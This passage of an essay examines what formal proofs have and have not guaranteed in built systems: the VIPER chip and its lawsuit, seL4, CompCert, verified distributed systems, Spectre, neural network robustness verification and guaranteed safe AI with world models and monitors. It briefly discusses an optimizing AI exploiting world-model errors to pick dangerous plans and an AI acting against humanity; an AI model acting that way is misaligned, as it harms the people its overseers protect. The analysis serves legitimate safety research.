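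If the warning system at Thule had run on a computer that never departed from its program, Fetzer's gap would have disappeared, but the moon would still have set off the alarm. Even if the designers had closed Smith's gap by anticipating everything in the sky, a chip could still have failed and caused a false warning of missiles, as the Pentagon believed one did in June 1980.

In the same online discussion, Johnson gave an example that unintentionally shows how easily people can guard against one gap and miss the other. Patients had died after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and Johnson had heard that an operator had typed in too large a number. He said he would have prevented this by letting only one subroutine turn on the power, and only after it checked that the requested power was below a safe limit. Then he would *know* that the program could never ask for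 a fatal amount. He considered that the computer's comparison operation might break, which is Fetzer's gap, but thought this much less likely than a mistake by the operator.

Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied that Johnson had the story wrong. The machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Even if Johnson's subroutine had worked perfectly on a perfect computer, patients would still have died, because he had assumed the only danger was too much power. The accidents are not evidence for either gap, since Leveson blamed poor programming. A proof might have exposed the errors if somebody had required that the beam never come on without the filter.

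In practice, Smith's gap probably does more damage than Fetzer's. McCarthy remarked that we would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason for programs failing to meet their specifications. Engineers have good ways to deal with hardware failures, such as testing a chip before selling it, learning from the failures of millions of identical copies, and having several computers vote on the answer. But voting does not help when all the computers rely on the same false assumption about the sky, and experience with millions of chips does not help anyone predict what an enemy's decoys will look like. Fetzer's gap matters more where failures are not independent, as in a nuclear war, or where one wrong digit can do irreversible harm.

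The difference also has a more basic cause. A computer is part of the world, and its circuit diagram is a model of it, so Fetzer's gap can be seen as a case of Smith's gap. The computer is an unusual case because manufacturers build chips to fit the diagram and discard those that don't, whereas nobody can make the moon, patients or enemy generals fit a model this way.

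## What proofs have and have not covered in built systems

In 1988 a small English firm, Charter Technologies, advertised a chip called VIPER ("verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability") that came with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Nobody had finished the proof, though the chips seem to have worked. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott had designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations.

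There was demand for such claims. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that in 1986 a British government advisory council had suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

### Four descriptions of one chip

The designers kept VIPER simple so that people could reason about it. It has few instructions and no interrupts in the usual sense, and it stops when it detects an error. Even so, a direct proof that its logic gates carry out its instructions was out of reach in the 1980s. The team planned to connect the two through a series of descriptions, each more detailed than the last:

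- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers a programmer can see.
- The major-state level divides an instruction into steps, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
- The block level describes the main parts of the chip, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit.
- The gate level is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the masks for manufacturing.

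A proof that each level correctly implements the one above it would guarantee that the gates carry out the instructions. The Ministry of Defence hired a group at Cambridge to check the upper part of this chain with HOL, a proof assistant descended from LCF, and Avra Cohn did the work. The consultants Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt later reviewed the whole chain for NASA and accepted only one link as a formal proof (*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, 1991).

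| Link | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Cullyer's hand proof, then Cohn's machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Cohn's proof is complete |
| Top level to blocks | Cohn's analysis of over 7 million steps | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | No proof |

Cullyer's hand proof took three weeks. Cohn's machine-checked version took six months, but it exposed an error in his proof that a human reader could miss. In the major-state description, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched.

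But the complete link covered very little. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not require evaluating it, so the proof would have succeeded even if the chip added numbers incorrectly.

The block level did describe the arithmetic. Cohn deduced what each instruction does to the registers at that level but did not prove that this matches the top level. For an addition, one description keeps the last 32 bits of a 34-bit sum and the other keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. A person can see that these agree, but proving it in HOL required a theory of bit strings that nobody had yet developed. Cohn judged that finishing would take much more work and offer little further research interest. VIPER's designers read through her results and found no obvious errors.

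For the lowest link, RSRE used a form of simulation that it called intelligent exhaustion. Testing every combination of inputs to a 32-input AND gate would take more than 4 billion patterns. But a single low input makes the output low whatever the others are, so an engineer can set one input low and mark the other 31 as unknown. Doing this for each input takes 32 patterns, and one more with all the inputs high covers the remaining case.

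The trick works much less well for adders, because a carry can depend on every digit to its right. RSRE therefore tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit in slices of four bits and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole. It also did not prove that its 6,000 patterns covered every case. The simulation used a different language from the proofs, and nobody could prove that the translation between the two languages was right. Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", though they thought the designers had specified it more thoroughly than usual.

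Brock and Hunt worked for Computational Logic, an Austin company that was developing its own verified processor, so they had an interest in the verdict. But Cohn had come to much the same conclusion, and Cullyer wrote "agreed" at several points in the margin of a draft of their review. More work could close at least one gap. Wong (1993), in *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU*, proved in HOL that the four-bit slices together do what the whole arithmetic unit should, for all thirteen of its operations.

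### Features missing from the top level

Even a complete chain would have left out some of the features that were supposed to make VIPER safe. An operator can reset the chip, and it stops by itself if the memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level description includes neither feature. Cohn therefore had to assume that nobody resets the chip during an instruction and that the memory always answers in time. As she pointed out, a chip with a complete proof could still go wrong when somebody reset it.

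The top level also defines addition as an operation on strings of 32 bits, without relating it to the addition of whole numbers. A programmer who wanted to run the division program on VIPER and extend its proof to the chip would need to know that the subtraction instruction subtracts correctly whenever it doesn't signal an overflow. Brock and Hunt found that this could not be proved from VIPER's specification. It could be proved from the specification of their own company's chip, which is why colleagues could build a verified assembler and compiler on top of it.

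### Cohn's warning about the word "verified"

Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, worried about how buyers would interpret the advertisements. She wrote that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or its designers' intentions, because neither is a formal object. A proof relates two descriptions that lie between the intentions and the chip. Her account therefore includes both Smith's gap, on the side of the intentions, and Fetzer's denial that proofs apply to physical machines, on the side of the chip.

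She found errors in the top two descriptions of VIPER that were not in the finished chips. The manufacturers were already building chips when she started, and they seem to have worked from different documents. The errors in the descriptions therefore did no harm, but for the same reason, a proof about the descriptions gave little protection against errors in the chips.

Cohn also made mistakes of her own. The designers had supplied the block level partly as drawings, which she had to turn into logic with some guesswork. In her first attempt, she swapped the names of two lines. HOL accepted everything she deduced from this, and the results looked plausible. She found the mistake late in the work, through an unsystematic inspection. A different slip was found because the designers thought one of her results looked odd.

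She thought people could keep using the word "verified" but should say which descriptions a proof connects, which features it omits and what it assumes. She said she was no expert in reliability, but guessed that a chip verified only at an abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other. That seems right for VIPER as it stood in 1989, since the one complete proof left out the arithmetic.

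### The lawsuit over VIPER

Charter had obtained its license in January 1988. Cohn delivered a critical report to RSRE that May, but Charter claimed nobody showed it her findings until mid-1989, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded to a mailing list. By then an Australian company, Teknis, was building a railroad crossing control system around the chip. In July 1990 Teknis was threatening to sue as well. The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

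Charter took the ministry to the High Court in January 1991. One of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming a proof. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard. MacKenzie observes that judges would otherwise have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. He and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to do this.

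Nobody had found a fault in the chips, so the case was only about the word "proof". The ministry's best defense would have been that mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs either. This might have excused the unfinished link to the block level, where the remaining steps looked routine, but not the link to the gates, because even an informal proof has to cover every case and nobody had shown that the 6,000 patterns did. It is less clear that the false claim ruined Charter, because VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses and most customers preferred familiar processors whose bugs they already knew.

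### seL4, a kernel with a complete proof

Twenty years later, a group in Australia finished the kind of proof that VIPER's designers had hoped for, but for software. The program was seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system's core reduced to the parts that need full control of the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as a more abstract specification allows.

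The designers also used a chain of descriptions. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and a tool translated it into the logic of a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. One proof connects the abstract specification to the translated prototype, and another connects it to the C code, which a programmer wrote by hand for speed. The chain avoids VIPER's problem with translations. The final theorem relates the abstract specification directly to the C code that the compiler receives, so a mistake in turning Haskell into logic or into C would have made the proof fail.

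Klein and colleagues use a short piece of C to show why they wanted more than tests:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Testing the two-line program with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, executes every part of the code and reveals no errors. But the first branch divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and the second does when x = 0 and y = −1. A tester would think of these cases in a program this short, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every case in a program with thousands of lines.

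The theorem implies that no program can make the seL4 kernel crash, that every request to the kernel finishes, and that the kernel never reads or writes beyond the end of an array. It doesn't imply that a computer using seL4 will never freeze, because the drivers and applications are separate programs. Klein and colleagues didn't claim that the theorem made the kernel secure for every purpose, and they noted that their model might be too coarse to show information leaking through covert channels.

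The group had designed the seL4 kernel with the proof in mind. It runs on one processor and ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points, so its steps never interleave. This is true of the code that people use, whereas the team verifying the MSX spacecraft's software had removed interleaving only from the copy they verified.

### What users of seL4 still have to trust

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to the Trustworthy Systems home page, the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. It leaves out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

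A proof never eliminates the trusted base, the set of things a user has to take on trust, but it can replace a large, new and complicated item in that set with smaller or older ones. Before the proof, someone who relied on seL4 had to trust all its code as well as the compiler and the processor. Afterward, they could stop worrying about most of the code, provided that they trusted Isabelle and that the specification was what they wanted. (Security engineers use "trusted computing base" to mean the parts of a system that could break its security, which include the seL4 kernel whether or not it has been proved correct.)

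People can then work on the items that remain. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein checked the compiled machine code for seL4 against the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler to translate it correctly. The tests Paulson describes target some of the other items.

Gernot Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's designers, counted the errors the project found. Testing found 16, while verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The project spent only two months on debugging and testing, so the 16 do not show how many errors a determined tester could have found. The errors in the specification support Smith's observation that people have to correct both the program and the specification before the two agree. They also show that a proof can do more to improve a specification than his factoring example suggests.

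### Ten million lines at the same rate

The project took about 25 person-years. By Heiser's breakdown, about 12 went into verifying the kernel, 10 into general proof tools, and most of the rest into designing the kernel. He estimated that verifying a similar kernel again would take 6. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 27 lines for each verified line of C. That is less than half the ratio in De Millo and colleagues' story of the 20,000-line proof, which they meant to be discouraging.

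Suppose we apply these rates to the 10 million lines that Smith thought missile defense would need.

25 person-years ÷ 7,500 lines × 10,000,000 lines ≈ 33,000 person-years

At Heiser's lower figure of 6 person-years, the result is 8,000 person-years. Finishing in ten years would take between 800 and 3,300 people working full time, nearly all of whom would need a rare skill. The proof would have about 270 million lines. Trustworthy Systems describes a printout of the seL4 proof as a stack half a meter high, so a printout of this proof would be more than 650 meters high.

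This is a rough illustration, not an estimate, because there is no reason to expect effort to grow in proportion to a program's length, and it could grow much faster. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does, and each new operation must preserve all of them. If the numbers of facts and operations both grow in proportion to the program's length, the number of combinations grows with the square of that length. On the other hand, kernel code is unusually intricate, tools have improved since 2009, and engineers could divide a large system into parts that cannot interfere with one another and verify only the most important. None of this would have helped with missile defense until somebody knew what to write in the specification.

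### Searching for errors in a verified compiler

People who verify a program are not the best judges of what they missed. In two studies, other researchers looked for errors after the proofs were finished.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of compiler testing by Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs for which the rules of C allow only one result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the numbers they printed. If one translation's number differed from the others, its compiler was probably at fault. The researchers reported more than 325 errors that the developers had not known about, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated at least one program.

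One of these was CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues had verified with a proof assistant. They proved that any translation CompCert produces behaves as the original program should. The theorem does not rule out CompCert stopping without producing a translation, much as a Hoare triple does not rule out a program running forever, so the handful of crashes the Utah group found did not contradict it.

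The group also found six mistranslations from CompCert's front end, which read the program and prepared it for the verified part. One of them involved this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

One C expression tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is either 0 or 1, which is always true. CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, 4,294,967,295, so the result came out false. The error was in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Leroy later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

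Two more errors came from the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. One instruction has 16 bits for a distance in memory, which allows values down to −32,768. CompCert sometimes gave it a lower value, such as −44,432. The description omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one.

The researchers also found many errors in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. They ran Csmith against a later development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. This is a very strong result for program verification. But Csmith's programs are random and have no purpose, so this kind of test can only show whether a compiler follows the rules of C, not whether its users get what they want.

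### Errors in three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three more ambitious programs, the research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, for example to keep copies of the same data. Getting the copies to agree when messages arrive late or machines fail is very difficult, which makes it a good subject for proofs. The group read and tested the code, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the rules the computers use to coordinate.

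They found 16 errors, none of them in those rules. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the tools the developers used to check the proofs.

| Verified software | Errors in verified code | Errors in the specification | Errors in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, counting only wrong output | 0 | 0 | 8 |
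| Three distributed systems | 0 | 3 | 13 |

(One could also count CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC as an error in a specification, since the theorem is stated in terms of it.)

Some of the errors could crash a server or give a user the wrong data. Chapar's proof depended on each message arriving no more than once, but the layer beneath it sent messages in a way that could deliver duplicates. This is a false domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's sense.

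Most of the errors were at the edge of the verified code, so Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for that edge, which could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. The most practical lesson of the study is probably that testers can skip what has been proved and use the time to test the proof's assumptions.

### Spectre and the hardware assumption

All these proofs assumed that the processor works correctly. In January 2018, researchers including Paul Kocher disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre, which exploited a design feature of most fast processors of the time.

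Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a table before reading the entry there. The check may have to wait for a value from memory. To save time, the processor predicts that the check will pass, as it has before, and carries on. An attacker can supply a position far outside the table, where a secret byte is stored. The processor reads the byte and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the contents of that place stay in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The attacker times an access to each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the secret byte.

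The program is correct by any ordinary specification, since it never returns an entry from outside the table and its Hoare triple is true. The processor also behaved as documented, because its manual covered the values that instructions produce and not how long they take. The false assumption was that work the processor discards leaves no observable trace. A proof that a kernel returns the right results still holds, but a proof that one user can't discover another's secrets does not if it depends on that assumption. Klein and colleagues were therefore right to be cautious about covert channels.

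Fetzer's argument brings to mind a transistor that fails without warning, but Spectre affected every chip of a given design from the day it left the factory. Three such processors voting on an answer would all have leaked the same byte. The chips matched their description, which did not cover timing.

### Processor proofs in 2025 and 2026

A commercial processor design now has much of the proof that VIPER's team attempted. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) reports a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, a small 32-bit processor that Microsoft developed from an existing open design. The processor adds hardware checks that stop a program from using memory without permission. According to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, this protection deals with more than two thirds of memory vulnerabilities if the hardware implements it correctly.

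"Correctly" here means in agreement with a description of each instruction in Sail, a language designed for the purpose. The description has the same role as VIPER's top level. The researchers proved that the processor's exchanges with memory always match those the description prescribes. Their proof covers any number of clock cycles, while many hardware proofs cover only a limited number from the start. The researchers also worked with Microsoft to add the proof to the design's repository, so that it is about the text from which people make chips, which Cohn had complained was not true of VIPER's proofs.

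*COSMIC Formal Verification* (Ploix, 2026) presents similar work on another processor, CHERI-CVA6. Ploix also compares the whole processor with its instructions instead of verifying it block by block.

These proofs would have addressed most of Brock and Hunt's complaints about VIPER. They would not have revealed Spectre, because they check that the processor makes the prescribed exchanges with memory but not how long those exchanges take. The protection also depends on the Sail description being right.

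### How far the evidence goes

In the two searches, skilled researchers tried hard to find errors in verified code and found none, while the same methods found many in the unverified code next to it. Errors also occur in proof checkers, as the flaws in Lean showed in 2026, but these too lie in the trusted base. So when someone reports an error in a verified system, it makes sense to look first at the specification and at whatever the proof assumed.

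The evidence comes from very few systems. The searches covered one compiler and three research prototypes, and seL4 adds one kernel whose error counts come from its own developers. VIPER is a poor test for or against proofs, since its proof was incomplete and nobody reported a fault. Specialists wrote all this software, chose problems that suited their methods, and kept most of it small. The counts also depend on where people looked. A larger trusted base has more places to find errors, so 13 out of 16 is not the probability that the next error will be there.

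These studies also do little to answer Smith's question. Their specifications describe events inside computers and the messages between them, where engineers decide what the relevant objects are. None covers missiles, patients or traffic. Even so, three of the 16 errors in the distributed systems were in specifications that experts had written for a subject they understood well. An equivalent study of a missile warning system would have to compare the specification with what is actually in the sky, and no one has a tool like Csmith for that.

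## Guarantees about AI systems that rest on a model of the world

People wrote seL4, CompCert and the CHERIoT-Ibex processor step by step, so a proof could follow their reasoning. A neural network is instead a long formula with a few hundred to many billions of parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the formula gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples. You can read every parameter of a network that detects pedestrians without finding a statement of what a pedestrian is. There is usually no specification to compare the network with either, since people tend to train a network when they don't know how to write a specification.

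### Local robustness

Researchers therefore prove more limited properties of networks. The standard example is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if every input within a distance ε of x gets the same answer. For an image, the distance is usually the largest change in any one brightness value, so the property is

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where f(x) is the network's answer and xᵢ is the i-th brightness value in the image.

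Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest between tools that try to prove such properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One set of problems uses color images with 3,072 brightness values each and lets every value change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so each image has up to 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits and too many to test.

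A verifier covers them all at once by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take. Simple ranges are often too loose. Suppose one part of a network calculates a + b, another calculates a − b, and the final score is the first minus the second, which equals 2b. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the score lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so it is always positive. But a verifier that keeps only ranges calculates that a + b lies between 0.1 and 1.2 and a − b between −0.2 and 0.9, which gives a score between −0.8 and 1.4. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, avoids much of this looseness by passing formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. When the result is still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

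The networks in the contest had between about 100 and 138 million parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the problems, so they don't show that anyone proved anything about the largest network. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems involved changing only a single pixel. Today's chatbots use transformers, but the two transformers in the contest were cut down because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. These smaller transformers classified only about 60 percent of test images correctly.

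Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, calls the parameters of AI systems "completely intractable to reason about" in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers a network with a few billion parameters very small, but one with 3 billion would be more than 20 times as large as the largest in the contest.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verifiers treat the numbers in a network as real numbers, while a computer rounds them. Hoare's division proof had a similar problem, since it was about integers of unlimited size. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules for checking a claimed counterexample, an input that breaks the property. They admit that an input very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on how the software does the arithmetic. Hatfield-Dodds thinks rounding makes the proofs irrelevant, but that is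 too strong. If the right answer wins by 0.5 and someone has shown that rounding changes the scores by at most 0.001, the conclusion still holds.

### Every picture of a pedestrian

Even a perfect proof of local robustness covers few of the images that a car's camera will take. If a camera photographs a pedestrian in a black coat against a white wall, then moves enough to shift the image sideways by one pixel, the values along one edge of the coat change from 255 to 0. Hardly anyone would notice, but this is 255 times the change allowed in the problems with 3,072 values. A pedestrian who opens an umbrella or uses a wheelchair changes the picture far more.

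Local robustness also requires only that the answer stay the same, not that it be right. If the network mistakes the pedestrian for a mailbox, a proof of local robustness shows that it will make the same mistake in all the nearby images. To prove that a network recognizes every picture of a pedestrian, someone would first have to define the set of such pictures formally, and nobody knows how to do this.

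One way around the difficulty is to use a second network that generates images. The contest included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers connected it to a generator that produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the center line, the error in its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check the controller's response to every image the generator can produce. But the generator is a model, in Smith's sense, of the camera's images, so it leaves things out, and the proof doesn't establish that it can produce an image of the real taxiway after a snowfall.

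### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building such a model deliberately and extending it from camera images to everything the AI system might affect. This family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

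Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 meters per second every second. It needs at most 40 meters to stop, because 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40. Its AI system proposes keeping that speed for the next 0.2 seconds.

1. The world model predicts that the car will travel 4 meters in that time and could then stop within another 40.
2. The safety specification, written in the same terms of positions and speeds, requires that the car always be able to stop before it reaches anyone.
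3. The verifier checks whether the road is clear for 44 meters. If it is, the car carries out the proposal. If not, a simple backup program brakes.

The AI system can be as large and opaque as its designers like, because the verifier can check each proposal instead of the network that made it. This largely avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection about parameters. The car must still recognize pedestrians to find out whether the road is clear. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to define correct recognition formally, but point out that people can still specify safety for the car as a whole.

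They also explain why local robustness is not enough. Without a world model, people can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. A requirement that nobody get hurt is about outcomes, and McCarthy had already observed that proving it takes a theory of how the world responds.

The parts fit easily onto Smith's diagram of the computer, the model and the world.

| Smith's diagram | Guaranteed safe AI | The car |
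|---|---|---|
| Computer | AI system or its proposal | Keep going for 0.2 seconds |
| Model | World model | Positions, speeds, braking |
| Relation between computer and model | What the verifier checks, using the specification | The car can stop within 44 meters |
| World | World | The street |
| Relation between model and world | No proof | Whether the road is dry enough to brake that hard |

Smith complained that designers often leave their model implicit. A world model is written down so that other people can read and criticize it, which is the advantage Jackson and Zave claimed for writing down domain assumptions. But by Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, it should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. If Smith is right that nobody can tell beforehand which omissions will matter, nobody can be sure that a world model meets this condition.

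### Adding up the risk

A proof relative to a world model is a conditional statement, and we can calculate what it is worth when we are unsure of the condition. Suppose the probability of harm is at most ε when the world model is adequate (ε is now a probability, not a distance between images), and the world model is inadequate with probability δ. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to harm. So

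P(harm) = P(harm and adequate) + P(harm and inadequate) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is at most 0.010001. Improving the proof until ε is zero would lower this bound only to 0.01. Halving δ would lower it to about 0.005.

The true risk may be much smaller, because a car can have a faulty model and still not hit anyone. If only one in a hundred inadequate models led to harm, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. But to claim that figure, someone would need to know how the system behaves in situations the model doesn't describe.

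Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for systems that act in steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of model error each time, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96.5 percent after an hour and less than 50 percent after 20 hours. Supporters therefore suggest approving an AI system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. This helps only if people can discover a faulty model in the meantime, because otherwise the risks from each period add up as before.

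Both calculations treat the chance of a faulty model as fixed, which is doubtful for an AI system that searches for the best plan. Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans, and the world model wrongly shows ten dangerous ones as safe and more effective than the rest. A plan chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of being one of the ten, but the system will always choose one of them because it picks the plan that looks best. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same effect in specifications as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone uses it as a target. They conclude that a specification for a system that plans well may have to be highly accurate, and the same must be true of the world model.

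### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because its supporters must still convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent their time on threat modeling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. The bound supports his view when δ is much larger than ε, because more work on the proof then achieves almost nothing.

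Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers tests, which also depend on assumptions about future use. But it doesn't show that the guarantee is strong, because somebody still has to notice what the model omits. Threat modeling is a method for doing that.

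Andrew Dickson, another critic, points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. He cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

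Dickson thinks most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. He argues that showing a new virus to be harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell, which had 2 billion atoms, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Whoever ran the simulation would also need measurements of the body to start from. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1,400 terabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes.

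Supporters reply that a guarantee doesn't require such detail. A world model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and the proof may need nothing more. The model can also combine several theories, with a probability for each. Where even probabilities are unavailable, it can list what might happen, and the proof must then cover every possibility. For example, the car's model can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 meters a second, without predicting where she will walk.

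This answers Dickson's demand for complete simulations, but the more a model allows, the more likely it is to include what really happens, and the less anyone can prove from it. If the model allows a child to run out from behind any parked car, the only provably safe speed on many streets may be walking pace. Designers can also allow only for possibilities they have thought of. A model that lets pedestrians move in any direction does not help when a mattress falls off the truck ahead. At Thule, the designers could have allowed for echoes from anything at any distance, including the moon, but then they could not have proved that an echo meant a missile.

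### Narrow tasks and known physics

A second reply is to choose tasks with a manageable model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had earlier written about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds took them to want a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that they meant a biological safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that the machine can't make any sequence that isn't on the list.

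A proof of this kind is much more feasible, because the requirement is mainly about the machine. The board must judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and no proof establishes that they are. Supporters have also suggested a more ambitious test that compares every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether the virus can get in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it relies on the assumption that a sequence can harm people only by helping something enter their cells. Dickson points out that someone might instead insert the sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

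Supporters also concede that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because no one can formally specify safe conversation. They recommend it for electrical grids and supply chains. These uses are sensible but less ambitious than the 2024 paper's examples, which included a medical diagnosis system and an AI system that would stabilize the climate.

As a third reply, Dalrymple and colleagues note that the best current theories of physics appear completely accurate for ordinary conditions on Earth. In principle, people could prove that a world model is a faithful simplification of those theories, and add to the specification that the system must stay within the conditions where they apply. They admit that this would take an immense amount of computation.

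Such a proof would eliminate errors about how things behave, but the system could still be wrong about which things are present. It can't deduce from the laws of physics alone whether a child is standing behind a parked car. The moon's echo in 1960 was consistent with every physical law the radar's designers believed in.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could carry out a complicated plan against humanity, accurate world models must be possible, because the system would need an accurate understanding of the world. But that understanding might be in a form that no person can read or check. It would also need to be accurate only about the system's own plan, while a world model meant to guarantee safety has to be accurate about every plan the system might propose.

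Dickson's last objection is that even if a buyer can check a proof about a DNA machine, she can't easily tell whether the machine in her laboratory is the one the proof describes. If she uses a chatbot on the internet, she can't inspect the computer at all. Cohn had made a similar point about VIPER. Inspections and tamper-resistant chips can reduce this doubt, but then the guarantee also depends on them.

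### Monitoring, and Smith's later book on judgment

Supporters don't expect the world model to be perfect, so they also want to monitor the system in use. A monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup program if they disagree. For example, if the car can slow by only 2.5 meters per second each second on a wet road, it needs 80 meters to stop instead of 40. A monitor that detects the loss of grip early enough can make the car slow down before it has to stop.

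A monitor that catches 99 of every 100 inadequate models before they do harm would reduce the bound's δ from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Critics remark that anyone with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but adding a monitor is still a good idea.

A monitor has to detect a difference between the model and the world in time, but a car may not measure its grip on the road until it brakes. A monitor also checks only quantities that someone decided to measure. The officers at NORAD who doubted the alarm in 1960 relied more on judgment.

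Smith returned to this ability in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers do well, from judgment, careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsibility. People with judgment hold their descriptions accountable to the world. When a description stops fitting, they may reconsider what kinds of things there are to describe, rather than just correct a number. Smith thought neural networks had an advantage over earlier AI because they did not depend on categories a designer had set in advance, but he argued that they still only reckoned, since nothing mattered to them.

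Neural networks don't fit Smith's 1985 premise that designers write a description of their model into the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues say the assumptions about the world are instead implicit in the training data. Smith's conclusion still holds, because training data also leave things out. A network trained without examples of wheelchairs may fail to recognize a person in one.

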